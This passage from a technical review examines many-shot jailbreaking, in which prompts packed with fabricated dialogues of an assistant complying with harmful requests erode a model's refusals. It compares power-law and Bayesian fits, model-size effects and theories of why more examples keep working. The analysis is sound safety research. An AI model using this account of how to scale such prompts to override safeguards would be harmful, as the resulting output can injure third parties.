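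In the paper's other results, the threshold doesn't carry over to different tasks. With 48 examples and made-up role tags, the model gave inappropriate answers to only 1% of the same harmful requests. In the equivalent test with insults, 54% or 73% of the answers were inappropriate, depending on which model judged them. Yet the prewritten insulting answers had the higher NLL per token, so by that measure the model should have been less likely to insult people.

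The other approach, used in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024), is to measure only the opening words of a compliant answer. This comes closer to measuring whether the model complies, but every example answer in the paper's set began with the same words. The model could learn to repeat that opening without complying, or it could begin a compliant answer differently.

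### Harmless tasks follow the same formula

The formula also describes in-context learning that has nothing to do with safety. Anil and colleagues tested six sets of questions:

- LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning about a passage
- TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions
- Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to
- TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge
- CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning
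- CREAK, which asks whether claims are true or false

On all six, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target answer fell roughly as a power law in the number of examples. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" also cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that ordinary text becomes more predictable, following a power law, as the preceding text gets longer.

Anil and colleagues take these results as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If it does, weakening those mechanisms to block the attack would also make the model worse at learning legitimate tasks from examples. The argument is plausible, but similar curves are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because very different processes can produce power laws. The comparison also changes both the task and the model. The harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude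 2.0, while most of the harmful ones used Claude 2.0 itself, which had learned to refuse.

### The bounded power law

The ordinary power law fails when there are no examples, where it gives an infinite NLL. Even with a few examples the fit can be poor. Anil and colleagues describe the curves for the psychopathy questions as becoming straight only "with enough shots". They therefore also tried a "bounded" power law:

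NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The extra constant, n_c, marks roughly where the curve bends. When n is much smaller than n_c, the bracket is close to one and the NLL stays near C + K, which is now its value with no examples. When n is much larger, the curve behaves like an ordinary power law with exponent α.

Suppose again that C = 5, α = 0.7 and K = 0, and that n_c = 10. The NLL is 5 with no examples, 4.7 with one, 3.1 with 10 and 0.9 with 100. Reaching 0.1 takes about 2,660 examples, ten times as many as under the ordinary law. A tester who stopped after one or two examples would see little effect and might wrongly conclude that the model was resistant.

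The researchers fitted this bounded version to psychopathy questions, using models of several sizes from a family older than Claude 2.0, and found it accurate even for short prompts. They acknowledged that it might fit better simply because it has an extra constant to adjust. Arora and colleagues add that the researchers gave no theoretical justification for the bounded law.

The smoothness of the published curves doesn't show which version is right. A prompt with 64 examples gives an NLL for each of its 64 answers, because the model computes every answer's probability from the text before it. Anil and colleagues averaged these values over many overlapping prompts, so neighbouring points on a curve come from largely the same questions. This reduces the noise in the trend, but it also makes 64 points along a line far weaker support for the formula than 64 independent measurements would be.

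### Four curves compared

Arora and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the candidate formulas, testing the ordinary and bounded power laws against a logistic curve and a Bayesian one. The logistic curve is C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K, which differs from the bounded law only in that the 1 is outside the power. The Bayesian curve is based on the assumption that the model updates the probability of each task the examples could come from. For a single task, the ordinary power law has three constants to fit and each of the others has four.

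To score a curve, the researchers took the typical gap between its predictions and the measured probabilities, then divided by the average measured probability. An error of 0.05 therefore means the curve is typically off by 5% of the average.

The first test used synthetic data, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had to learn. They trained small models from scratch on sequences of symbols from five random processes. They then showed each model more and more sequences from one process and recorded the probability it gave to the correct next symbol. To test how well each formula predicted, they fitted it to the first part of the curve and measured its error on the rest. The table averages their results over five sizes of model. For the last row, they fitted and scored the formulas on the whole curve.

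| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 | 0.0814 | 0.1138 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| All | 0.0279 | 0.0274 | 0.0268 | 0.0272 |

With only 5% of the points, the Bayesian curve had the lowest error, about a fifth below that of the power law. This case is the hardest and the most useful, since the formula is meant to predict results for long prompts from results for short ones. With 10% of the points, the power law was slightly better on average, and with half of them, the four curves were practically equal. The logistic and bounded curves fitted the complete data best but predicted worst from 5% of it, which suggests that their extra flexibility let them fit noise in the early points.

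The Bayesian advantage also depended on Arora and colleagues simplifying their formula by setting some of its constants equal. The original version had an error of 0.1820 when predicting from 5% of the points, the highest of any formula they tried. So the result supports the simplified formula more than the general idea that models update their beliefs in a Bayesian way.

The second test used seven chat models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks were CREAK, LogiQA, three sets of personality questions and a set of harmful requests based on HarmBench. This time the researchers fitted each formula to the whole curve, so the test measured fit and not prediction. The average errors were nearly the same: 0.160 for the logistic formula, 0.163 for the Bayesian, 0.164 for the bounded and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences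 were not statistically significant.

Nearly all of the small gap in average error between the power law and the Bayesian curve comes from one case, the harmful requests put to Gemma 7B. There the power law's error was 0.63 and the Bayesian curve's was 0.42.

All four formulas did worst on the harmful requests. Errors ranged from about 0.01 to 0.11 on the personality questions, but from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to more than 1.2 for Gemma 2B on the harmful requests. These errors are divided by the average probability the curve was meant to describe, so a value above 1 means the curve was typically off by more than that average. This scoring may explain part of the poor fit, because it magnifies errors when compliance is rare. The data were also limited, with 50 prompts for each model and task and context windows of about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

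Because the scoring compares raw probabilities, it also barely penalizes a formula that predicts one in a million when the true figure is one in a thousand. A developer who wants early warning from short prompts needs a formula that predicts such small probabilities accurately.

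## Whether larger models are more susceptible

Anil and colleagues ran the attack on Claude 2.0 models of five sizes (numbers of parameters), all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given chance of success. They also had larger exponents, so the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answer fell faster with further examples.

The paper claims only that the attack is "often" more effective on larger models, which "tend to" need fewer examples. It labels the models from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts, so outsiders can't work out how much difference a tenfold increase in size would make.

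The comparison also seems to rest on one-word answers, probably to the yes/no personality questions, because the NLLs in the plot are around 0.1 to 1, while those for insults and harmful requests reach more than a hundred. The paper refers readers to an appendix for results on insults, but that appendix shows only the psychopathy questions. Without harmful response rates for each size, there is no direct evidence that the "huge" model wrote out harmful instructions more readily than the "tiny" one.

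### A head start or faster learning

A larger model might need fewer examples because it starts out closer to giving the answer, or because it learns more from each example. An appendix to the same paper tries to separate these possibilities, using an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Anil and colleagues fitted a joint law for the number of examples, n, and the number of parameters, N:

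NLL = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The term containing n is the bounded power law without its floor, K. It falls as the prompt gets longer, in the same way for every model in the family. The term containing N replaces K and falls as the model gets larger, regardless of the prompt. Because the formula adds the two terms, the gap in NLL between a small model and a large one is the same at every prompt length.

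In an invented example, C_n = 4, n_c = 4 and α_n = 0.5, and the size-dependent part is 1.0 for a smaller model and 0.2 for a larger one.

| Examples | NLL, smaller model | Probability | NLL, larger model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.7% | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| 12 | 3.0 | 5% | 2.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 2.0 | 14% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 252 | 1.5 | 22% | 0.7 | 50% |

The larger model's NLL is 0.8 lower at every prompt length, which makes the answer 2.2 times as likely as it is for the smaller model. The larger model reaches an NLL of 1.5 after about 34 examples, while the smaller one needs 252. A model with a constant lead can therefore need far fewer examples without learning any faster.

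A steeper line on a logarithmic plot isn't conclusive either. A straight line through the values at 12 and 252 examples has an exponent of 0.23 for the smaller model and 0.38 for the larger one, even though α_n is 0.5 for both. The smaller model's line is flatter because its floor is higher.

The joint law fitted well on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. On those tasks, larger models started out better but did not improve faster as examples were added. However, the plots cover only four model sizes, and the size-dependent part of the formula has three constants, so it could match almost any steady trend across sizes. It is more meaningful that one curve, shifted up or down, matched all four models. Larger models also predict the wording of ordinary text better, so part of their initial advantage on written answers may have little to do with the task.

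The law failed on the psychopathy questions, the only test of undesirable behaviour in that appendix. The bounded power law described each model well on its own, so the effect of the examples apparently depended on the model's size. Anil and colleagues don't explain the failure, but it is consistent with the Claude 2.0 comparison. With enough examples, Claude 2.0 gave the psychopathic answer almost 100% of the time, which leaves little room for a floor to distort the slope. Faster learning is therefore the likelier explanation in tests with one-word answers, but the published results don't show whether the same is true for long harmful answers.

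### Examples that contradict earlier training

Other researchers have studied the effect of model size using harmless tasks in which the examples contradict what a model has already learned. The best-known study is *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by a team based mainly at Google. A different team devised the In-Context Attack.

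Each prompt contained 16 examples per class with the labels swapped, so that positive sentences were labeled "negative" and vice versa. The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the swap would keep its normal accuracy, while one that followed it would fall below the 50% expected from guessing. Averaged over several tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. The accuracy of small models changed little. The researchers concluded that the ability to override earlier knowledge emerges as models get larger.

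Their evidence on size is less clear than that conclusion suggests. OpenAI had not published the sizes of several of the models. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing, and the researchers classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small ones. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and method. Their accuracy fell as low as 31%.

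However, post-training changed the result. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further to follow instructions, never scored below chance at any of the three sizes. But text-davinci-002, which also belongs to a family trained to follow instructions, readily followed the swapped labels. The details of post-training seem to matter at least as much as whether a model has had any.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Larger models gained more from each increase in the number of examples. This supports the idea that larger models learn faster from a prompt, at least when they can't rely on what they already know about the labels.

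Later work confirms that larger models are more sensitive to labels, but does not show that they can always override what they learned before. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and Falcon models with 7 to 40 billion, using every number of examples that fit in the context window. Random labels hurt the predictions of the largest Llama 2 model on all nine tasks. But when the labels consistently opposed the models' existing preferences, performance typically plateaued before the models fully adopted the new labels. The attack on Claude 2.0 showed no such plateau on harmful requests, so swapped labels are an imperfect stand-in for jailbreaking.

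Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the swapped-label test on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With 16 examples, the larger ones followed the wrong labels more, in both base and chat versions. The researchers also offered an explanation based on very simple models whose best solutions they could calculate exactly. In one of these, the measure of size is r, the number of features of the input that the model can use. A small model keeps only the most important features, while a larger one also uses minor features and picks up more noise from them. If the small model already has every useful feature, the larger model's extra error is roughly

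(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M

where r′ is the larger model's number of features, S is the strength of the true signal, σ² is the amount of random error in the labels, and M is the number of examples in the prompt.

This may explain why larger models are easier to distract with a short prompt, but it explains many-shot jailbreaking poorly. The extra error shrinks as the number of examples, M, grows, because random errors average out. The examples in a jailbreak all show the model complying with harmful requests, and their effect grows with M.

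Small models can also follow misleading examples in some conditions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned swapped labels on text-understanding tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), by contrast, found that prompting alone did very badly on a reasoning task with "yes" and "no" swapped.

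The number of examples may explain some of the disagreement. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight examples from a sentiment task. Its accuracy was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with swapped ones, so it had stopped relying on its earlier knowledge but hadn't adopted the new rule. Bigelow and colleagues did get a model to swap its labels on financial sentences, but this took many more examples than getting it to adopt a personality trait. A test with a small, fixed number of examples can therefore make a model that needs more examples look unable to learn the task.

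In many-shot jailbreaking, the model also has an easier pattern to follow, since every example shows an assistant complying. Ming Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied something closer to this by giving all eight examples the same wrong label. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six base models, which had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, so even a very small model can follow the pattern when every example gives the same answer. Liu reports that larger models showed a stronger effect, measured as the drop from their accuracy with balanced examples. But on the main task, the largest model's drop was bigger only because it started with higher accuracy. It fell from 86% to zero, while a model a tenth of its size fell from 53% to zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept 12% accuracy and the 1-billion one kept none, which is the opposite of the trend Liu reports.

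### Size in later jailbreak studies

Arora and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes in any published many-shot study, using chat models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They plotted the probability of the target answer against the number of examples for each model, but did not report a trend with size. Their tables don't compare how easily the models comply, since they only show how well each formula fits each model's results.

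These curves would be hard to compare by size in any case, because the models come from two developers and several releases. The researchers ran the 405-billion-parameter model through an outside provider at reduced numerical precision, and the smaller ones on their own hardware. All the prompts were also short for many-shot jailbreaking.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* describes the attack as a general phenomenon in models "of sufficient size and context window length". No published test establishes what size is sufficient, but the attack works on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Chen and colleagues' tests, small models from the Llama and Qwen families complied several times as often as the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to which model will comply. The comparison doesn't show that greater size makes a model safer, because the developers had trained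 these models differently.

Studies of other jailbreaks also give mixed results. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) compared model sizes within several open model families, assuming that a developer uses the same safety training for every model in a family. That assumption is reasonable but untested. The attack succeeded more often on larger models in most of the families, but less often on larger Llama 3 models. With so few families compared, one exception is enough to make any general rule doubtful.

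*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) covers 40 models and concludes that the difficulty of an attack is more closely related to a model's safety training than to its size. Its best evidence is a comparison of MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL, which are the same size and share a base model. The version trained with reinforcement learning took an average of 16.9 rounds to break, and the base version took 5.3. This attack searches for a successful prompt over many rounds, so the numbers don't apply to many-shot jailbreaking, but the comparison shows how much resistance can differ between models of the same size.

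### What else changes with size

Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences. The Claude 2.0 models were all trained with reinforcement learning, but Anil and colleagues don't say whether every size received the same amount or whether it made harmful answers equally unlikely at every size. The same training can also affect small and large models differently.

Arora and colleagues had a version of this problem with their small synthetic models. When they trained every size for the same number of steps, the smaller ones had not finished learning. Later fine-tuning then changed what the small models had learned much faster than it changed the large ones, so training seemed to have a more superficial effect on larger models. Most of that difference disappeared when they gave each size the same amount of computation, although the larger models' priors still shifted more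 slowly.

A model's ability to use a long prompt can also change with its size. A model may look resistant only because it loses track of early examples. Arora and colleagues found that many models got worse near the end of their context window, and discarded the last tenth of each curve for that reason. If small models get worse at shorter prompt lengths, a comparison using long prompts will make large models look more susceptible. Giving every model the same context window doesn't remove the problem, because a model may not use all parts of a long prompt equally well.

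Newer models also differ in ways the 2024 comparison could not cover. Many reason at length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests this helped models resist misleading arithmetic examples. A larger successor may therefore learn faster from a prompt and still comply less often, because it has had different safety training or checks the request before answering.

Anil and colleagues expected the attack to be more effective on larger models unless developers fixed the weakness without damaging other abilities. Later commercial models have lower reported rates than Claude 2.0, but their sizes are not public. No later study appears to have repeated the original comparison using several sizes of a current model, with the same post-training and prompts of equal length. Until one does, the Claude 2.0 result is good evidence about one model family on short answers but a weak basis for predicting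 how the next generation will behave.

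## Theories of why more examples keep working

A good explanation of many-shot jailbreaking has to account for why additional examples keep having an effect into the hundreds, and why the exponent of the power law varies between tasks and, in the Claude 2.0 family, between model sizes. Researchers have looked for the cause in how a model combines information from different parts of a prompt and in the rules for updating probabilities. The averaging behind the published curves may also contribute.

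### Averaging inside an attention head

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which "attention heads" carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors (lists of numbers) that it reads from those tokens. Anil and colleagues built a toy model of in-context learning around a single head. It has three stages:

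1. Early layers gather the information in each example onto that example's last token.
2. One head gives equal weight to all of those last tokens and passes the average to the final question.
3. Later layers combine the average with the question to produce an answer. The examples have no other influence.

In a prompt such as "banana→yellow, grass→green, blood→red, sky→", the average would stand for something like "name the colour". The design simplifies earlier findings that models condense about ten examples into a single vector representing the task.

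Call the vector from the first example v₁, and so on. With n examples, the head outputs

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The examples are a random sample, so h differs by a random error from v, the average over all the examples that could have been in the prompt. As in an opinion poll, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Let f be the chance of a harmful answer for a given output of the head. For small errors, and treating the vectors as single numbers,

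f(h) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)(h − v) + ½ f″(v)(h − v)²

where f′ is the slope of f and f″ its curvature. Now average over many random prompts. The middle term disappears because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The squared error averages σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the individual vectors. This leaves

average success ≈ f(v) + ½ f″(v) σ² / n

Success therefore approaches a limit, f(v), and the remaining gap is proportional to 1/n. If the gap is 10 percentage points with 20 examples, it is 5 points with 40 and 1 point with 200.

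The curvature of f determines whether success rises or falls towards its limit. An S-shaped f curves downwards only in its upper half, so success rises towards a high limit but falls towards a low one. So the shrinking error alone can't explain a success rate that climbs and then levels off at, say, 30%.

Anil and colleagues describe a second route to the same result. Attention heads also give some weight to the marker at the start of the text. If this marker has as much weight as w examples, its share of the attention is

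w / (n + w) = 1 / (1 + n/w)

When w = 50, the marker gets a third of the attention with 100 examples and a fifth with 200. Adding examples dilutes the marker's contribution, even if the examples are all identical. The marker's share has exactly the form of the bounded power law, with an exponent of 1 and a bend at n_c = w.

Both routes also give an exponent of 1 for the negative log-likelihood (NLL), if the limiting probability isn't zero. More varied examples or a heavier start marker would change the height of the curve but not its exponent, so the toy model can't explain why measured exponents differ.

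Even with a floor, K, an exponent of 1 fits the published curve for insults poorly. About 89% of the fall in NLL between 1 and 64 examples would occur by the eighth example, whatever the values of C and K, but the published curve is much closer to a straight line on logarithmic axes. An attention head that weighted some examples more than others might produce other exponents, but Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work.

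### Examples as evidence about the assistant

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes from the examples, regardless of which parts of the network compute it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) set out the basic argument in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Training documents are coherent over long stretches, so a model can predict a document better if it infers what kind of document it is. The same ability lets it infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

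To test this, Xie and colleagues created GINC, a synthetic dataset of the kind that Arora and colleagues later used to compare formulas. Transformers trained on it learned in context, and so did LSTMs, an older type of network. A standard LSTM has no attention heads, so averaging by such a head can't be the only way to learn from examples.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to jailbreaks in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They adopt the idea of a model as a mixture of a harmful mode and a safe mode, and call the prior probability of the harmful mode λ. Each example multiplies the odds of the harmful mode, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If every example supplies the same evidence, e, then

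log-odds of the harmful mode = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + n e

Suppose the prior log-odds of the harmful mode are −10, a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and each example adds 0.05. For the table, suppose also that the model always complies in the harmful mode and always refuses in the safe mode.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of compliance | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −8.75 | 0.02% | 8.75 |
| 50 | −7.5 | 0.06% | 7.50 |
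| 100 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.01 |
| 200 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 300 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 400 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

The probability follows an S-shape, but the negative log-likelihood (NLL) isn't a straight line on logarithmic axes. It bends downwards ever more steeply, because each doubling of the number of examples divides the NLL by a larger number than the last. Going from 50 examples to 100 divides it by 1.5, from 100 to 200 by 7, and from 200 to 400 by about 15,000.

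In practice, the harmful mode might sometimes refuse and the safe mode might sometimes comply. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the success rate as

p_s + (p_h − p_s) × P(harmful mode)

where p_h and p_s are the chances of a harmful answer in each mode. If p_h is 70%, success levels off at 70% however many examples the prompt contains. This could explain a plateau but still wouldn't make the earlier part of the curve straight.

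To test the two-mode assumption, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles text and images, while it responded to prompts with different sets of examples. They then fitted one to four overlapping clusters to the recordings. Two clusters scored best on a standard measure that balances closeness of fit against complexity. This only weakly supports the theory, because the clusters might separate answers from refusals, and their existence doesn't show that the model weighs two modes using Bayes' rule.

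Arora and colleagues derived a more general curve that allows for any number of tasks. With two, the probability of the next example answer is

P = (ρ₁ P₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂ P₂^(kn+1)) / (ρ₁ P₁^(kn) + ρ₂ P₂^(kn))

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the two tasks, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the example answer under each task. After n examples, each task has a weight of ρ P^(kn), and the formula averages P₁ and P₂ using these weights. The log-odds of task 1 over task 2 are ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) + kn ln(P₁/P₂), so they rise linearly with n, as in the two-mode model.

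The derivation assumes that the examples are identical and that the model updates once after each. Real examples contain many tokens and vary in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues added the constant k, which they call an efficiency coefficient.

The constant k matters because a learner that gave every example its full weight would comply after far fewer examples than real models needed. If the harmful mode gives the malevolent answer to a yes/no question 99% of the time and the safe mode gives it 1% of the time, each example adds ln 99, or about 4.6, to the log-odds of the harmful mode. Four examples would then raise that mode's probability from one in a million to 99%. To reduce the evidence per example to the 0.05 in the table, k would have to be about 0.011, so each example would count as roughly a ninetieth of an observation.

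Some evidence supports the intended interpretation of the fitted constants. In small models trained on GINC data, the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they were in the data, and k tended to be higher for longer examples, which contain more information. But this doesn't explain why a chat model would discount examples so heavily.

The Bayesian account and the toy attention model also make conflicting predictions for very long prompts. In the Bayesian account, evidence adds up, so 400 examples should count for twice as much as 200. The attention model averages the examples, and the average hardly changes between 200 and 400 and doesn't reflect how many there were. The start marker's share of attention does depend on the number, since it shrinks as examples are added, but its effect also levels off.

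### Why later examples might count for less

If the examples are similar, each new one partly repeats the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues account for this by subtracting a penalty from the total evidence for every pair of similar examples. This can't be right for long prompts, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. If each example adds 0.05 and each pair subtracts 0.0001, the total peaks at about 500 examples and is back to zero by about 1,000.

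Bigelow and colleagues used a gentler discount in the curve they fitted to Llama's answers, which has log-odds of b + γ n^(1−α). They start from the Bayesian result that total evidence grows in proportion to n, then multiply that total by n^(−α). This α is not the exponent of the NLL power law.

This comparison of the two versions keeps the prior log-odds at −10 and sets α to 0.5, with γ = 0.707 so that both curves reach 50% at the same point.

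| Probability of compliance | Examples needed, constant evidence | Examples needed, declining evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 100 | 50 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 99.3% | 300 | 450 |
| 99.995% | 400 | 800 |

With declining evidence, the first example adds 0.71 to the log-odds and the 400th adds 0.018. Compliance starts to rise earlier and takes longer to become nearly certain, which is closer to the gradual climb in the experiments. A low prior also offers more protection. The halfway point is at

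n = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

so changing the prior log-odds from −10 to −20 raises the halfway point from 200 examples to 800. With constant evidence, it would rise only to 400.

This curve fits averaged one-word answers well but explains little. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount, which they did not derive from Bayes' rule, because earlier studies, including *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, had found that predictions improve as a power law. That is the pattern a theory needs to explain. Even with the discount, the NLL doesn't follow a power law, which would divide it by the same factor each time the number of examples quadruples. In the example, going from 50 examples to 200 divides the NLL by 7, and going from 200 to 800 divides it by about 15,000.

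### Averaging over many requests

A power law might also come from combining requests that differ greatly in difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues derived this for repeated attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This chance falls exponentially with k, so when p = 50%, all ten of ten attempts fail only about 0.1% of the time.

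Across a large set of tasks with values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1). This average follows a power law, even though the failure chance for any single task does not. It is still 9% after ten attempts because most of the easy tasks succeed early, leaving the average dominated by tasks with p close to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the hardest tasks determine the exponent. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average follows a power law with exponent b. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies that the density has this form near p = 0.

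Their data fit this account. Most of the leading models they examined showed the same pattern on 159 HarmBench requests. Llama 3 8B Instruct was the exception, and its average improved faster than any power law. It complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the average down.

The same thing could happen with many-shot prompts. In the two-mode model, the NLL falls roughly exponentially with n once the harmful mode becomes likely. If some requests respond to examples much more slowly than others, the average NLL across requests could look like a power law. Different mixtures of requests would then have different exponents, a variation the toy attention model can't produce.

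But this is only an analogy, because examples in a prompt are not independent attempts. The model reads them all before giving one answer. The averages also differ, because Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the success rates before taking the logarithm, while Anil and colleagues took the logarithm for each answer before averaging. The obvious test would be to plot a separate NLL curve for each request. If those curves were already power laws, averaging could not be the cause.

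Averaging can also produce a power law within the Bayesian account. One version of the account replaces the two modes with a continuous range of possible assistants, each with a fixed rate of compliance between 0 and 100%, all equally likely at first. After n examples of compliance, the probability that the next reply complies is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. For large n, the NLL is close to 1/n, which is a power law.

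So the sharp bend in the first table comes from assuming only two modes, not from Bayes' rule itself. An assistant that complies 99.9% of the time is hard to tell apart from one that always does, so the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than exponentially. However, the exponent is again 1. If n examples counted as only n^(1−α) observations, the exponent would be 1 − α, which could vary between tasks. None of these papers tests that combination on jailbreak data.

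### A theorem about long enough prompts

The Bayesian account suggests that enough examples can overcome any prior above zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, a year before Anthropic published its experiments. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem then needs three assumptions:

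- The model's probabilities for whole texts are a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight λ, which is above zero, and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − λ.
- The ill-behaved component has an average score of g or lower after any prompt, where g is negative.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the ill-behaved component, each new sentence adds on average more than β to the log-odds in that component's favour, however long the text already is.

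Under these assumptions, for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score for the next sentence below g + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

(ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

If λ is one in a billion and ε is 0.1, this comes to about 5 sentences when β is 5 and about 490 when β is 0.05. Making λ a thousand times smaller adds only 6.9/β sentences, or about 1.4 in the first case and 140 in the second. Training that only lowers the prior, λ, therefore increases the required prompt length by a limited amount.

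The proof again uses the Bayesian update, with each sentence in the prompt adding to the log-odds of the ill-behaved component until it dominates. The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, but Wolf and colleagues also prove that most long enough samples from the ill-behaved component would work if the evidence per sentence doesn't vary too much.

The analysis also covers real conversations, in which the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh them. A many-shot prompt avoids this because the attacker writes both sides of the dialogue.

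The assumptions are stronger than they may appear. A model isn't guaranteed to have a component that stays ill-behaved after any prompt, even though any probability distribution can be split into two parts and a language model normally gives every text some probability above zero. For example, a model could ignore its context and give a harmful reply to one request in a thousand, at random. Examples would have no effect on it, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Many-shot experiments show that examples do affect real models, but not that the assumptions hold at every length.

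Wolf and colleagues looked for signs of such components in Llama 2 13B Chat. They could not extract real components from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to display a bad trait and used it in place of the ill-behaved component. In one experiment on agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20 by comparing the copy with the unmodified chat model. In another, they gave the chat model text written by the copy, and the chat model's predictions converged on the copy's after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

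These experiments illustrate the theory more than they confirm it. The first uses the unmodified chat model as the well-behaved component, and the second uses it as the complete mixture. The theory requires the mixture to converge on the ill-behaved component but the well-behaved component to stay distinct from it. The experiments also tested agreeableness and hostility to immigration, not willingness to give dangerous instructions. Across their experiments, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 and ln(1/λ) at 18 to 30. With a margin of 0.1, those values imply prompts of one to seven sentences, far shorter than the prompts that Claude 2.0 withstood.

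A smaller β would close that gap, and β may also decline as the prompt grows. The result still holds if the evidence from the nth sentence is proportional to n^(−η), with η below 1. Total evidence then grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η), which is the form Bigelow and colleagues use. If the evidence fell faster than 1/n, the total could level off, and a low enough prior would never be overcome, however long the prompt. For example, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with a few hundred examples can't rule out that the total levels off in much longer prompts.

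### Tests of whether models update like Bayesians

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) presents a strict test of whether models learn from examples in the prompt as a Bayesian would. The test applies to data whose order carries no information, such as flips of the same coin. Suppose that after 50 flips a model puts the chance of heads at 60%. It then generates 25 more flips itself and estimates the chance again. The model has received no new information, so its estimate, averaged over many such runs, should still be 60%. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and every Bayesian learner that treats order as irrelevant must have it.

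Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 flips after seeing 50, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. The researchers also found failures with random numbers from a bell curve and with short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

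That conclusion holds for exact Bayesian updating, but the longer runs are weaker evidence against an approximate version. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors build up. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. A many-shot prompt also doesn't require the model to learn from its own output, since the attacker supplies all the examples.

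Another of their results is more relevant to jailbreaks. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty shrinks at a known rate as data accumulate, but the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly. One would expect this if later observations counted for less, as in the model of Bigelow and colleagues, although other kinds of inefficiency could have the same effect.

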